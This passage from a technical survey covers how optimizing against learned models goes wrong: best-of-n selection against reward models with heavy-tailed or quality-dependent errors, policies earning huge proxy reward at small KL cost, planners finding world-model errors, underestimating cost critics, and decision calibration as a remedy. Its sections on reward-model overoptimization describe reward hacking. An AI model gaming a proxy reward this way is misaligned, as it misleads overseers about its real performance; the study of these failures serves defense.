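The heavy-tailed model is better than the other model when selection is mild, but nearly useless when selection is strong. A developer who compared the two by keeping the top half of the candidates would choose the heavy-tailed model, which is the wrong choice for an agent that searches a thousand candidates.

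*When is Goodhart catastrophic*, a 2023 blog post by Thomas Kwa and Drake Thomas, explains this contrast, and *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives general proofs for independent errors. If the error's tail falls faster than any exponential and true value has no upper limit, selecting for ever higher scores raises the average true value without limit. If the error's tail is heavier than exponential and sufficiently heavier than that of the true value, the average true value returns to that of the base policy. Kwa and Thomas call this outcome catastrophic, but one commenter objected that it is only as bad as not optimizing at all.

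Exponential tails are the borderline case between lighter and heavier tails. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Whether or Where?* that when true value is bounded and errors have exponential tails, the average true value of the chosen action levels off as the search gets stronger. In the example, if the errors followed a Laplace distribution, which has exponential tails, with the same standard deviation of 2, that average would level off at 0.61.

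### Errors that depend on quality

If the scoring error is independent of an answer's true value, best-of-n does at least as well on average as a random draw, however heavy the error's tail. A higher true value raises an answer's score, so it can't reduce the answer's chance of being selected. If best-of-n stays below the base policy's average, the errors must therefore depend on the true value.

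Even normally distributed errors can then do serious harm. Suppose that errors have a standard deviation of 1 for good answers and 2 for bad answers, perhaps because the reward model was trained on fewer bad answers. An answer that scores 6 is then about 290 times as likely to be bad as good. Gui and colleagues prove that in such cases, extreme selection leads to answers with whichever true value has the largest error variance.

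Kwa and colleagues give another example, in which true value $V$ is standard normal and the reward model is exact except when $V$ is between −1 and 1, where it has normal errors with a mean of zero. Almost all very high scores then come from mediocre answers that the model overrated. Kwa and colleagues say the average true value approaches 0, but it actually approaches 1, because selection still favors the best of the mediocre answers. Making the reward model more accurate on the best answers has therefore removed most of the benefit of strong selection, since true value no longer grows without limit. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) gives a case with dependent, heavy-tailed errors in which true value falls to its minimum.

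### Why a KL penalty may not help

During reinforcement learning, developers often subtract from the reward a penalty proportional to the KL divergence. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, this penalty had the same effect as stopping training earlier, and it did not improve the gold score at a given KL divergence.

With heavy-tailed errors, a policy can get a very high reward at almost no KL cost. In the example above, an answer scores over 10,000 with a probability of about 1 in 100 million. Consider a policy that gives such an answer once in every 1,000 replies and otherwise acts like the base policy. These answers average a score of about 20,000, so the average reward rises by about 20. The KL divergence is only

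$$0.001 \times \log\frac{0.001}{10^{-8}} + 0.999 \times \log 0.999 \approx 0.01,$$

compared with 0.64 for best-of-4. The average true value hardly changes. Kwa and colleagues prove that for any heavy-tailed reward, some policy reaches an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence. With light tails this is impossible, because a small divergence allows only a small change in the average reward.

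The theorem shows that such policies exist, but it doesn't show that training would find them. They can't exist if the reward has an upper limit. Kwa and colleagues also searched for text that would get an extreme score from Starling 7B-alpha, an openly available reward model. The best text they found was so improbable that using it in 1% of replies would produce a KL divergence of about 13 and raise the average reward by only about 0.02.

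### Which kind of error do real reward models have?

The distribution of scores gives a first indication of how the error grows. Gui and colleagues suggest plotting the logarithm of the share of wrong answers that score above each level. A curve that falls ever more steeply indicates a light tail, a straight line indicates an exponential tail, and a curve that flattens out indicates a heavy tail. Kwa and colleagues found that the scores Starling gave to 16,000 texts written by a language model were approximately normally distributed.

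Light tails don't rule out errors that depend on quality, and Kwa and colleagues suspect that such errors explain the declines of 2022. Detecting them requires true outcomes. Let $Q(u)$ be the average true value of answers at score rank $u$, where $u=1$ is the top. The average true value of best-of-n is then

$$V(n) = \int_0^1 Q(u)\, n u^{n-1}\, du,$$

so a developer can estimate it from one set of answers for every $n$ up to the size of the set. It can decline only if $Q$ declines somewhere.

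Gui and colleagues did this for 13 learned reward models on five tasks with checkable answers, including mathematics, science questions and programming, using 32 answers per question. In 6 of the 65 model-task pairs, all in programming, the top-scoring eighth of answers were correct less often than the average answer. For at least three of the models, choosing the highest-scoring of 32 programs was 7.6 to 17.1 percentage points less accurate than choosing at random. By the argument above, these models' errors can't be independent of correctness. One of the three was a Starling model of the same size as the one whose scores had looked normal.

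A model's overall accuracy at ranking answers, which ordinary tests measure, predicted where limiting $n$ would help about as well as its accuracy among the top answers did. But no finite set of answers can show what happens in a much larger search. In simulations with one mildly heavy-tailed error, true value was still rising at $n = 512$, although the theory implies that it must eventually fall. A test with 32 answers per question could also easily miss a flaw confined to a model's top 1 in 10,000 answers, like the one in the earlier harm predictor, because such a flaw can change the accuracy of best-of-32 by at most 0.3 percentage points.

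## Does planning against a learned model amount to searching for adversarial examples?

An agent can also use a world model, a learned model that predicts how its surroundings change after each action, to search for the sequence of actions with the best predicted outcome. This resembles the search for an adversarial example, an input optimized until a model confidently gives a wrong output. In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) arranged blocks of color until an image classifier assigned a probability of 0.99 to "tabby cat". A planner adjusts actions in the same way until the world model predicts success.

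An attacker can also cause such errors. *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models* (Rathbun, Nöther and colleagues, 2026) studies attackers who slightly alter the images a world model receives. Even without an attacker, a planner's own search can find the model's errors.

Boney, Di Palo and colleagues demonstrated this earlier with a simulated chemical reactor in *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders* (2019). They trained a network on about half a million steps of the reactor's operation, then optimized 30 hours of valve settings to raise production. When they ran the plan in the simulator, the results were far from the network's predictions, and the pressure exceeded the shutdown limit of 3,000 kPa.

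They then penalized unfamiliar plans using a denoising autoencoder, a network trained to remove noise from recorded trajectories. It changes unfamiliar trajectories much more than familiar ones, so the size of the change can serve as the penalty. With this penalty, the plan reached its targets in about ten hours.

The strength of the optimizer mattered too. In a simulated running task without the penalty, a planner that followed the model's gradients failed completely, while one that used random sampling earned an average of 10,955 points. With the penalty, the gradient planner earned 12,796 and the sampling planner 12,967. The gradient method optimizes more efficiently, which makes it better at finding the model's errors. Agents trained with the penalty learned quickly but stopped improving after about ten episodes, probably in part because it discouraged them from trying anything new.

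### The cross-entropy method

The sampling planner in that experiment was the cross-entropy method (CEM). Tian and colleagues studied it in tasks where the goal is an image of the desired end state. With their settings, it works as follows:

1. Draw 300 sequences of 25 actions from a normal distribution.
2. Use the world model to predict where each sequence leads, and compute its predicted cost, which measures how far the predicted end is from the goal.
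3. Keep the 30 sequences with the lowest predicted cost.
4. Refit the normal distribution to those 30.
5. Repeat until 30 iterations are complete, then return the mean of the distribution as the plan.

The optimizer's curse arises in step 3. The predicted cost is $\hat c = c + e$, where $c$ is the true cost and $e$ is the model's error. If $c$ and $e$ are independent and normally distributed with equal variances, the lowest tenth of predicted costs average 1.75 standard deviations below the mean, and half of that distance comes from the errors. The model therefore underestimates the cost of the kept sequences by an average of 1.24 standard deviations of the error.

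Step 4 carries these underestimates into the next round. A neural network tends to make similar errors on similar inputs, so new sequences drawn near the 30 survivors are likely to have underestimated costs too. If the errors of different sequences were unrelated, most of them would cancel when the planner averaged the survivors.

The errors also come to matter more as the search narrows. Under the same assumptions, but with any variances $\sigma_c^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$, the share of a difference in predicted cost that carries over to the true cost is

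$$\frac{\sigma_c^2}{\sigma_c^2 + \sigma_e^2},$$

which has the same form as the earlier shrinkage factor. When the remaining candidates have similar true costs, $\sigma_c^2$ is small and the errors decide most of the ranking. Tian and colleagues measured this share by executing 50 candidates from one iteration. It was 85% at iteration 10 and only 44% at iteration 20. By the formula, the variance of the errors rose from about 0.2 times that of the true costs to about 1.3 times.

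### When more planning makes the plan worse

Those measurements come from Wall, a simulated task in which an agent must go through a door in a wall to reach its goal. Tian and colleagues ran CEM on 148 Wall problems with DINO-WM, a publicly released world model, and executed the current plan after every iteration. The success rate peaked at 0.56 after 11 iterations, then fell to 0.39 after 30 and 0.28 after 60. The typical predicted cost kept falling through all 30 standard iterations, while the true cost rose after iteration 11.

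The adversarial rate measures the damage as the share of problems that the final plan fails, among those solved after at least one iteration. On Wall this was 64 of 122 problems, or 52%. Part of this figure reflects plans that alternate between success and failure. The planner never solved more than about 83 of the 122 problems at the same iteration, so even stopping at the best iteration would have missed a third of them. Compared with stopping there, searching on to iteration 30 lost a net of about 25 problems.

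Keeping the plan with the lowest predicted cost from any iteration would not help. In all 61 Wall problems where a comparison was possible, the failing plan had a lower predicted cost than the successful one.

Tian and colleagues repeated the test on thirteen combinations of world model, task and planner. Some used MPPI (model predictive path integral control), which gives sampled sequences more weight the lower their predicted cost. The last two columns compare the success of the final plan with and without a remedy, the round-trip check:

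| World model and task | Planner | Adversarial rate | Success | Success with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM, Wall | MPPI | 68% | 0.24 | 0.55 |
| DINO-WM, Wall | CEM | 52% | 0.39 | 0.76 |
| LeWM, Reacher | CEM | 47% | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| JEPA-WM, Wall | MPPI | 32% | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| LeWM, Cube | MPPI | 17% | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| LeWM, Cube | CEM | 16% | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| JEPA-WM, Wall | CEM | 14% | 0.71 | 0.75 |
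| LeWM, PushT | CEM | 8% | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| LeWM, TwoRoom | CEM | 7% | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| LeWM, TwoRoom | MPPI | 7% | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| JEPA-WM, PushT | CEM | 6% | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| DINO-WM, PointMaze | CEM | 0% | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| DINO-WM, PushT | CEM | 0% | 0.92 | 0.88 |

Seven combinations lost 14% to 68% of the problems they had solved, and the other six lost at most 8%. Planning therefore sometimes amounts to searching for adversarial examples, but whether it does depends on more than the planner. For example, CEM with DINO-WM lost half of its solutions on Wall and none on PushT or PointMaze.

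### Why novelty scores miss these plans

One defense is to reject plans that look unlike the training data. Tian and colleagues tested several scores for detecting such plans, using problems that CEM had solved at an earlier iteration. The researchers measured how often each score ranked a failing plan as more suspicious than a successful one; guessing would give 0.5. The distance from the predicted end state to the nearest training example scored 0.47 on Wall and 0.46 on Cube, a task in which a robot arm moves a cube. The best of the other novelty scores reached 0.56 on Wall and 0.63 on Cube, and the predicted cost reached 0.51 and 0.55.

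These scores use only the states that the model predicts, and the planner has already optimized those states to resemble the goal. Since the goal is an ordinary image, the prediction for a bad plan also looks ordinary. On Wall, all but one of the failing plans had a predicted final state as close to the training data as a real image is.

The actions themselves are slightly more informative, because some failing plans on Wall use larger actions than any in the training data. Limiting actions to the range of the training data raised success on Wall from 0.39 to 0.52. But it lowered success from 0.64 to 0.61 on Cube, where only 3% of planned actions were out of range. The failing plans on Cube mostly combine ordinary actions into a sequence whose result the model predicts wrongly.

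### The round-trip check

The round-trip check compares a plan's actions with the model's own predictions. These world models predict one state for every block of five actions. A small second network $g$, trained on real transitions, looks at two consecutive states and estimates the sum of the five actions between them. The planner applies $g$ to the predicted states and adds a penalty when the estimated sums differ from the planned ones:

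$$\tilde c(a) = \hat c(a) + \frac{\lambda}{H} \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \big\| g(\hat z_t, \hat z_{t+1}) - s(a_t) \big\|^2.$$

Here $H$ is the number of blocks, $\hat z_t$ and $\hat z_{t+1}$ are the predicted states before and after block $t$, $s(a_t)$ is the sum of that block's actions, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

The check uses sums because many different blocks connect the same two states. Five steps of length 1 end in the same place as one step of length 5 followed by four pauses. On TwoRoom, another navigation task, a network could explain 96% of the variance in the sums but none of the variance in the individual actions. A penalty on individual actions would therefore apply to good plans too.

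The penalty only has to rank a bad plan below a better one for the same problem, which happens when the bad plan's extra penalty is larger than its advantage in predicted cost. This is easier than finding one cutoff that separates good plans from bad ones across all problems.

On Wall, the check raised CEM's success rate from 0.39 to 0.76 and cut the adversarial rate from 52% to 10%. Stopping the search at its best iteration gave a success rate of 0.56, and penalizing disagreement among five world models gave 0.61. The check doesn't require retraining the world model and added between 0.2% and 3.1% to planning time.

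It brought no significant gain for the six combinations with low adversarial rates, and success was lower in five of them. Tian and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the adversarial rate first, on about 50 problems. This requires executing many plans, some of which will fail, so it is better done in a simulator than on real streets.

The second network can also make errors, and the planner now searches against both. When the researchers doubled the search on Wall to 60 iterations, success with the check fell from 0.76 to 0.65. This suggests that a long enough search also finds plans that pass the check and still fail.

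Replanning reduces the need for the check. Many agents execute part of a plan, observe the result and plan again. The standard procedure for Wall also stops each search after 10 iterations, before the plans get worse. With replanning and this limit, CEM succeeded in 88% of the problems by its second plan without the check, and in 89% with it. On Cube, the check still raised success from 70% to 81%. Replanning can't help if the first plan does something irreversible.

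### Wrong position labels

The effect on Wall is large because the released training data are inconsistent. The images show the agent moving two units for each unit of action, but the stored positions record only one. The model learned both, so it predicts that an action will move the agent only half as far as it really does. CEM's failing plans exploit this error with actions that are too large.

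The model's validation loss was normal, as expected if the held-out positions contain the same mistake. Retraining on the same data cannot remove this bias. On a set of 50 problems, further training with the original labels brought CEM's success to only 0.42, compared with 0.84 with corrected labels. On the full set, correcting the labels raised success to 0.82 and cut the adversarial rate to 5%.

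The study's most dramatic result, a loss of 52%, therefore comes mainly from faulty data, and not every world model should be expected to lose as much. But planning exposed a mistake that the usual validation had missed. Losses also occurred on Cube and Reacher, which involve a different world model and different tasks, so planning can go wrong without this particular mistake.

### Why a harm limit attracts underestimated actions

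So far, the planner has minimized a single predicted cost. An agent can instead pick the action with the highest predicted value among those whose predicted harm is within a limit. An action whose true harm exceeds the limit can then pass only if the predictor underestimates that harm. If such actions also tend to earn more, the agent will usually choose one when one passes.

Suppose the delivery robot has a limit of 2%. Safe routes earn €5 and carry a true collision risk of 1%, which the predictor rates correctly. Risky routes earn €8 and carry a true risk of 5%. The predictor rates 80% of these at 5%, 10% at 9% and 10% at 1%, so its errors average zero. If the errors on different routes are independent, the results depend on how many risky routes are available:

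| Risky routes available | Chance that at least one passes | Predicted risk of the chosen route | Average true risk of the chosen route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 1.4% |
| 5 | 41% | 1% | 2.6% |
| 10 | 65% | 1% | 3.6% |
| 20 | 88% | 1% | 4.5% |

The overestimates don't compensate for the underestimates, because the limit blocks a risky route whether it is rated 5% or 9%. Tightening the limit to 1.5% changes nothing, and a limit below 1% blocks the safe routes too. A calibration check would reveal little, because with 90 safe routes and 10 risky ones, the routes rated 1% have an average true risk of about 1.04%. The route the robot chooses has an average true risk of 3.6%.

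Errors that all options share are also more dangerous when an agent must stay within a risk limit than when it only ranks options. If a predictor halves every risk, the ranking of routes stays the same, so an agent that only wants the safest route still picks it. But an agent with a 2% limit will now accept true risks of up to 4%. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024) make this point about training in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Reward estimates can be far off and still useful if they preserve the order of the actions, but a small error in estimated cost can put a policy on the wrong side of its limit.

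### Cost critics

Constrained reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to earn reward while keeping its average total cost under a limit $d$. The cost might count collisions or seconds spent above a speed limit. A learned model called a cost critic, $Q_c(s,a)$, estimates the total future cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$. Many methods choose the policy that maximizes

$$Q_r(s,a) - \lambda\,\big(Q_c(s,a) - d\big),$$

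where $Q_r$ is the estimated future reward. They raise $\lambda$ when the estimated cost exceeds the limit and lower it otherwise.

When $\lambda$ is positive, the policy favors actions with low estimated cost, so the optimizer's curse tends to make the estimates for its chosen actions too low. Training compounds this bias because the critic learns each state's cost partly from its own estimate for the next state. Each update moves $Q_c(s,a)$ toward $c + \gamma Q_c(s',a')$, where $c$ is the immediate cost, $s'$ and $a'$ are the next state and action, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor slightly below 1. If every step adds an underestimate of $b$, the total approaches $\gamma b/(1-\gamma)$, which is $99b$ for $\gamma = 0.99$.

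Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) measured this bias in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* by comparing critics' cost estimates with average costs over 1,000 simulated episodes. Two standard methods consistently underestimated the cost across several tasks. Wu and colleagues found severe underestimation in a third method, which also often exceeded its cost limit.

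### Ensembles of cost critics

One remedy is to train several cost critics and combine their estimates cautiously. Wu and colleagues use the mean plus $k$ standard deviations, which raises the estimated cost of actions on which the critics disagree. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the highest of four estimates and describes this as a heuristic.

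*Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization* (Guo, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) applies the mean-plus-deviation rule to agents that learn only from recorded data. The algorithm increases reward when the cautious estimate of cost is safely under the limit, reduces cost when the estimate is well over, and pursues both aims in between. In four tasks where simulated robots must run without speeding, the average cost was 0%, 30%, 79% and 89% of the limit. An older method without this rule met the limit on one task, but its cost on the other three was 8 to 64 times the limit. These results don't isolate the effect of the ensemble, because the new method also keeps the policy close to the recorded behavior.

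As with reward models, shared errors limit how much an ensemble can help. Gao, Ding and colleagues found that taking the higher of two critics' estimates reduced the underestimation but did not eliminate it.

### Remembering unsafe states

The paper's method, MICE, raises the critic's cost estimate for states similar to those where the previous policy incurred a cost. It stores those earlier states and compares each new state with the ten most similar. The closer the match, the larger the extra cost the critic learns. MICE also compares the critic's estimates with the costs that actually follow, and reduces the extra cost if the critic has begun to overestimate.

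MICE kept the average cost under the limit of 25 throughout training in four speed-limit tasks. In four navigation tasks, it exceeded the limit less than the standard methods did and earned similar or higher rewards. Adding a fixed amount to every cost estimate worked less well. It lowered the reward, and adding 5 led to more violations than adding 3.

The theoretical guarantee is much weaker than these results. It allows each updated policy to exceed the limit by up to

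$$\frac{\sqrt{2\varphi}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

minus the expected extra cost. Here $\varphi$ limits the KL divergence between successive policies, and $\epsilon$ is the largest average change in future cost that one step of the new policy can cause in any state. With the paper's settings of $\varphi = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, this is about $1{,}400\,\epsilon$. The proof also uses exact cost values, so it doesn't cover the estimation errors that MICE is meant to correct. And a memory of past harm gives no warning about a danger unlike anything the agent has met.

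### Collisions in simulated traffic

Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, counted actual failures. They trained driving policies with five methods and ran each policy 2,000 times in three traffic scenarios. The table gives the number of collisions, with the number of runs that timed out in parentheses:

| Method | Overtaking | Intersection | T-junction |
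|---|---|---|---|
| CPPOPID | 331 (0) | 183 (0) | 195 (0) |
| SACLag | 194 (2) | 33 (0) | 55 (0) |
| CAL | 186 (1) | 23 (1) | 36 (17) |
| ORAC | 97 (887) | 18 (12) | 28 (86) |
| COX-Q | 99 (0) | 12 (0) | 21 (5) |

SACLag uses a pair of cautious cost critics. CAL is Wu and colleagues' method. COX-Q, Li and colleagues' method, uses critics that each predict a range of possible costs. It pools these predictions and can discard the lowest ones to counter underestimation of costs. The version of ORAC in this test uses the same kind of critics but explores differently during training. CPPOPID learns only from its current policy's experience and usually needs more of it, so its many collisions may partly reflect too little training.

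The researchers trained each method only once, so small differences, such as 12 collisions versus 18, could easily be due to chance. Even COX-Q crashed in 5% of the overtaking runs, partly because other cars in the simulator change lanes instantly and without signaling. ORAC crashed about as often there and failed to reach its goal within the 60-second limit in 44% of runs.

In separate navigation tasks, where costs are rare, COX-Q also underestimated costs early in training and exceeded its cost limit. Li and colleagues conclude that when costs are rare, underestimation is a bigger obstacle than how the agent explores.

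## Can predictions be calibrated on the agent's own choices?

In the earlier example with a 2% harm limit and ten risky routes, an ordinary calibration check revealed little, even though the route the robot chose had a predicted risk of 1% and an average true risk of 3.6%. The owner would have noticed the error by comparing predictions with outcomes for only the routes the robot chose. Decision calibration requires predictions to pass this kind of comparison. They must be right on average within each group of cases where they lead to the same action.

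### Decision calibration

Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, introduced the idea for companies that supply predictions to many users. Their example is a model that gives probabilities for seven diagnoses from a photograph of a skin lesion. Hospitals that use it differ on how bad an unnecessary treatment is compared with a missed cancer. They could all rely on the model if it were fully calibrated, meaning that among patients who get the same list of seven probabilities, each diagnosis occurs as often as predicted. But there are too many possible lists to check. Even with every probability rounded to a multiple of 10%, there are 8,008, and with 20 diagnoses there are about 20 million.

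A hospital that only decides whether to treat doesn't need all these checks. Let $f(X)$ be the predicted probabilities for patient $X$, $\ell(a,Y)$ the loss from action $a$ when the outcome is $Y$, and $a_f(X)$ the action with the lowest predicted loss. Let $\hat Y$ be an imaginary outcome drawn from the predicted probabilities. Decision calibration requires

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(a_f(X), \hat Y)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(a_f(X), Y)\big].$$

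The left side of the equation is the loss the hospital expects, which it can calculate before any outcome is known. The right side is the loss it actually incurs. The two must be equal for every loss function in a chosen class, including when a hospital with one loss function follows the decision rule suited to a different loss function.

For the class of all loss functions with $K$ actions, Zhao and colleagues prove that this is the same as having unbiased predictions within each group of cases that lead to the same action, whichever of those loss functions determines the actions. Noarov, Ramalingam and colleagues (2023), in *High-Dimensional Prediction for Sequential Decision Making*, start from the condition on groups and apply it to a list of particular decision makers. For each of them, it reads

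$$\mathbb{E}\big[Y - f(X) \mid a_f(X) = a\big] = 0 \quad \text{for every action } a.$$

Here $Y$ is a list of numbers, with a 1 for the correct diagnosis and a 0 for each of the others.

### What the agent gains

Suppose the loss is linear in $Y$, as it always is when $Y$ marks one of a finite number of outcomes. Then the condition implies, for any two actions $a$ and $a'$,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(a', Y) \mid a_f(X) = a\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(a', f(X)) \mid a_f(X) = a\big].$$

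In the cases where the agent chose $a$, its predictions therefore give the right average loss for $a$ and for every alternative.

Setting $a' = a$ and averaging over all actions shows that the agent's estimate of its own expected loss is correct. The expected disappointment is zero, so the optimizer's curse disappears on average.

The agent also can't gain by systematically swapping one action for another. Suppose it considers a rule such as "take the park path whenever the predictions favor the canal path". Let $s(a)$ be the action that replaces $a$ under such a rule. Then

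$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(s(a_f), Y)] = \mathbb{E}[\ell(s(a_f), f(X))] \ge \mathbb{E}[\ell(a_f, f(X))] = \mathbb{E}[\ell(a_f, Y)].$$

Both equalities follow from the condition, and the inequality holds because $a_f$ has the lowest predicted loss. Swap regret, the most an agent could have reduced its loss by using any rule of this kind, is therefore zero here.

An agent with a harm limit keeps the first of these benefits. If the robot takes only routes with a predicted risk of at most 2%, and its risk predictions are unbiased for the routes it takes, the average true risk of those routes is at most 2%. The argument about swaps no longer works, because a swap could bring in a more profitable route that the limit had blocked.

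### Choices as groups

In 2018, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proposed multicalibration as a standard of fairness. It requires a predictor to be calibrated within each of many groups, which may overlap, such as women and patients over 60:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[Y - f(X) \mid f(X) = v,\; X \in G\big] = 0 \quad \text{for every prediction } v \text{ and group } G.$$

A group can also depend on the prediction itself. In *Reconciling Model Multiplicity for Downstream Decision Making* (2024), Du, Ngo and Wu define one group for each action, made up of the cases where the prediction leads to that action. Decision calibration is then a relaxed form of multicalibration, because the predictions need only be right on average within each group, not at every value $v$. Noarov and colleagues also allow groups that combine a choice with its context, such as "the robot took the canal path at night".

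The correction depends on how the chosen routes are grouped. In the example with the 2% limit, the true risk of all the chosen routes averages 2.6 percentage points above the prediction. Treating them as one group and adding 2.6 points to each predicted risk would put the safe €5 routes over the limit too. If the €8 routes have their own group, their correction is 4 points and the €5 routes need none.

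Groups that depend on context also help when the selection rule uses information that the predictor lacks. Zhao and colleagues consider only decision rules based on the prediction itself. But in the earlier example with 100 candidates, treating "the action with the highest goal score" as a group would reveal that the chosen action, rated at 1%, has a 63% risk of harm.

### Patching the predictor

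The algorithm for decision calibration repeatedly finds a biased group and corrects it. The version in Du and colleagues works as follows:

1. Sort the cases into groups by the action that the current predictions lead to.
2. In each group, compare the average outcome with the average prediction. Find the group with the largest gap, after multiplying each gap by the share of cases in its group. If this product is below a tolerance $\varepsilon$, stop.
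3. Add the gap to every prediction in that group, keeping the results between 0 and 1.
4. Recompute the choices and return to step 1.

Suppose a crowd sometimes blocks the canal path, and a camera records this every morning whichever way the robot goes. A blocked canal path costs the robot 10 minutes. The park path always costs 3 minutes, so the robot takes the canal if the predicted chance of a blockage is below 30%. There are six kinds of morning, all equally common:

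| Morning | Initial prediction | After patch 1 | After patch 2 | After patch 3 | After patch 4 | True frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4% | 16% | 16% | 5% | 5% | 8% |
| B | 12% | 24% | 24% | 13% | 13% | 17% |
| C | 24% | 36% | 32% | 32% | 38% | 51% |
| D | 32% | 32% | 28% | 17% | 17% | 10% |
| E | 60% | 60% | 56% | 56% | 62% | 56% |
| F | 80% | 80% | 76% | 76% | 82% | 75% |
| Mean squared error (squared points) | 216 | 144 | 133 | 73 | 55 | |

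At first the robot takes the canal on mornings A, B and C. Its predicted chance of a blockage on these mornings averages 13.3%, but the true average is 25.3%, so the first patch adds 12 points. This raises the prediction for C above 30%, so the robot now takes the park path on C, D, E and F. The predictions for these four mornings average 52%, compared with a true 48%, so the second patch subtracts 4 points. That moves D to the canal group, where the predictions are now 11 points too high on average. The third patch subtracts those 11 points, and the fourth adds 6 points to C, E and F. The predictions for both groups are now unbiased, so the algorithm stops. On a new morning, the robot starts from the original prediction and applies the same four patches in the same order.

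Before patching, the robot's predicted loss was 2.17 minutes per trip, but its actual loss was 2.77 minutes. After patching, both were 2.08 minutes. The method guarantees only that the predicted and actual losses match, and in other examples patching can increase the actual loss.

Every patch can change the choices, so it may seem that the algorithm could go on forever. It can't, because every patch reduces the mean squared error. Suppose a group contains a share $P$ of the cases and has a gap of $b$. Adding $b$ to its predictions changes the squared error within the group by

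$$\mathbb{E}[(Y-f-b)^2] - \mathbb{E}[(Y-f)^2] = -2b\,\mathbb{E}[Y-f] + b^2 = -b^2,$$

so the error over all cases falls by $Pb^2$. The algorithm continues only while $P|b| \ge \varepsilon$, which makes the fall at least $\varepsilon^2$. For a yes-or-no outcome, the error is at most 1 at the start and can never be negative, so there can be at most $1/\varepsilon^2$ patches. The proof works however the groups change between patches. Zhao and colleagues correct all $K$ groups at once and prove a limit of order $K/\varepsilon^2$ steps.

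They tested their algorithm on photographs of skin lesions, with a network that was about 90% accurate. Before patching, a hospital choosing between treatment and no treatment would usually have incurred a much larger loss than the network predicted, but afterwards the two nearly matched. They also tried 500 random loss functions with three actions. About five steps were enough, and the network's accuracy rose by 0.4 percentage points. On ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, the method still helped with 1,000 categories, but the benefit was smaller and the patches overfitted more easily.

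### Calibrating while acting

Patching uses a fixed set of past cases, whereas Noarov and colleagues calibrate predictions during use, in a loop they call predict-then-act. In each round, the algorithm gives more weight to groups whose predictions have been too high or too low so far. It then makes a prediction, partly at random, that keeps the weighted bias from growing much whatever the outcome. The agent acts as if the prediction were correct and observes the outcome.

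This works even if the outcomes respond to the agent's past behavior, as when pedestrians start to avoid a path that the robot often uses. After $T$ rounds, the bias in a group that occurred $T_E$ times is at most of order

$$\frac{\ln(d\,N\,T)}{\sqrt{T_E}},$$

where $d$ is the number of predicted quantities and $N$ is the number of groups. An action that the agent has taken 100 times therefore has a bound ten times as large as one it has taken 10,000 times.

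The method can also handle very large sets of actions if the actions are built from shared parts. A network of $d$ streets may contain up to $2^d$ routes, but the algorithm only has to predict the cost of each street. It guarantees that, on any listed set of days, no fixed route would have done much better on average than the routes the agent chose. One such set could be the rainy days when the chosen route included a toll road. This guarantee is weaker than low swap regret over all routes.

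### Unbiased but uninformative

The blockage rate over all six mornings is 36.2%. A predictor that always returned this figure would be decision calibrated, but the robot would always take the park path and lose 3 minutes per trip, compared with 2.08 minutes with the patched predictor. Starting from a good predictor gives some protection against this outcome, because patching can't increase its squared error.

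Individual predictions can also remain wrong. On morning C, the patched prediction is 38% but the true frequency is 51%. Rare actions are a greater danger, because the tolerance applies to the gap multiplied by the group's share of cases. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, an action the agent takes in 1% of cases could have a predicted risk of zero, cause harm every time, and still meet the tolerance. For a harm limit, the owner should set a tolerance for the gap itself, which requires enough data on each action.

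Two decision-calibrated models can recommend different actions for the same case. Du and colleagues prove this with an example like this one. Suppose 40% of patients have a 10% chance of being ill, and the other 60% have a 90% chance. Each of two models wrongly puts a different tenth of all patients, all of them high-risk, in the low-risk group. Both models predict 26% for their low-risk group, which is correct on average, and 90% for everyone else. A hospital that treats patients whose predicted risk is above 50% would get conflicting advice about a fifth of its patients, 90% of whom are ill.

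When the two models disagree, the outcomes show which predictions to correct. An earlier method by Roth and colleagues makes the models' predictions agree, but Du and colleagues show that this can lead to worse decisions. Their method, ReDCal, corrects the worse model on the cases where the two disagree, then makes it decision calibrated there. On ImageNet and test images of skin lesions, ReDCal reduced the loss from decisions more than the earlier method did. Running ReDCal after ordinary decision calibration also reduced the loss more than decision calibration alone.

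### How much data it takes

The number of samples that Zhao and colleagues' method needs grows polynomially with the number of outcomes, the number of actions and $1/\varepsilon$. This assumes that the loss is linear in what the model predicts. Suppose the robot's loss increases only if a delivery takes more than 30 minutes. Correctly predicting an average of 25 minutes then isn't enough to determine the expected loss, because the robot might always take 25 minutes, or take 10 minutes half the time and 40 the other half. One solution is to predict more features of the outcome, such as the probability of exceeding each time limit, but some classes of loss functions need an enormous or infinite number of features.

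In *Dimension-Free Decision Calibration for Nonlinear Loss Functions*, Tang, Wu and colleagues (2025) prove that with $m$ features, even checking decision calibration takes at least on the order of $\sqrt m$ samples if the agent always takes the action with the lowest predicted loss. Suppose a predictor gives $m$ very different predictions equally often. Its errors could be random noise, or each prediction could be consistently too high or consistently too low. In the second case, the predictor is not decision calibrated, because under some loss function the agent takes one action when the prediction is too low and another when it is too high. But the two cases look the same until some prediction occurs twice, which takes about $\sqrt m$ samples, as in the birthday problem.

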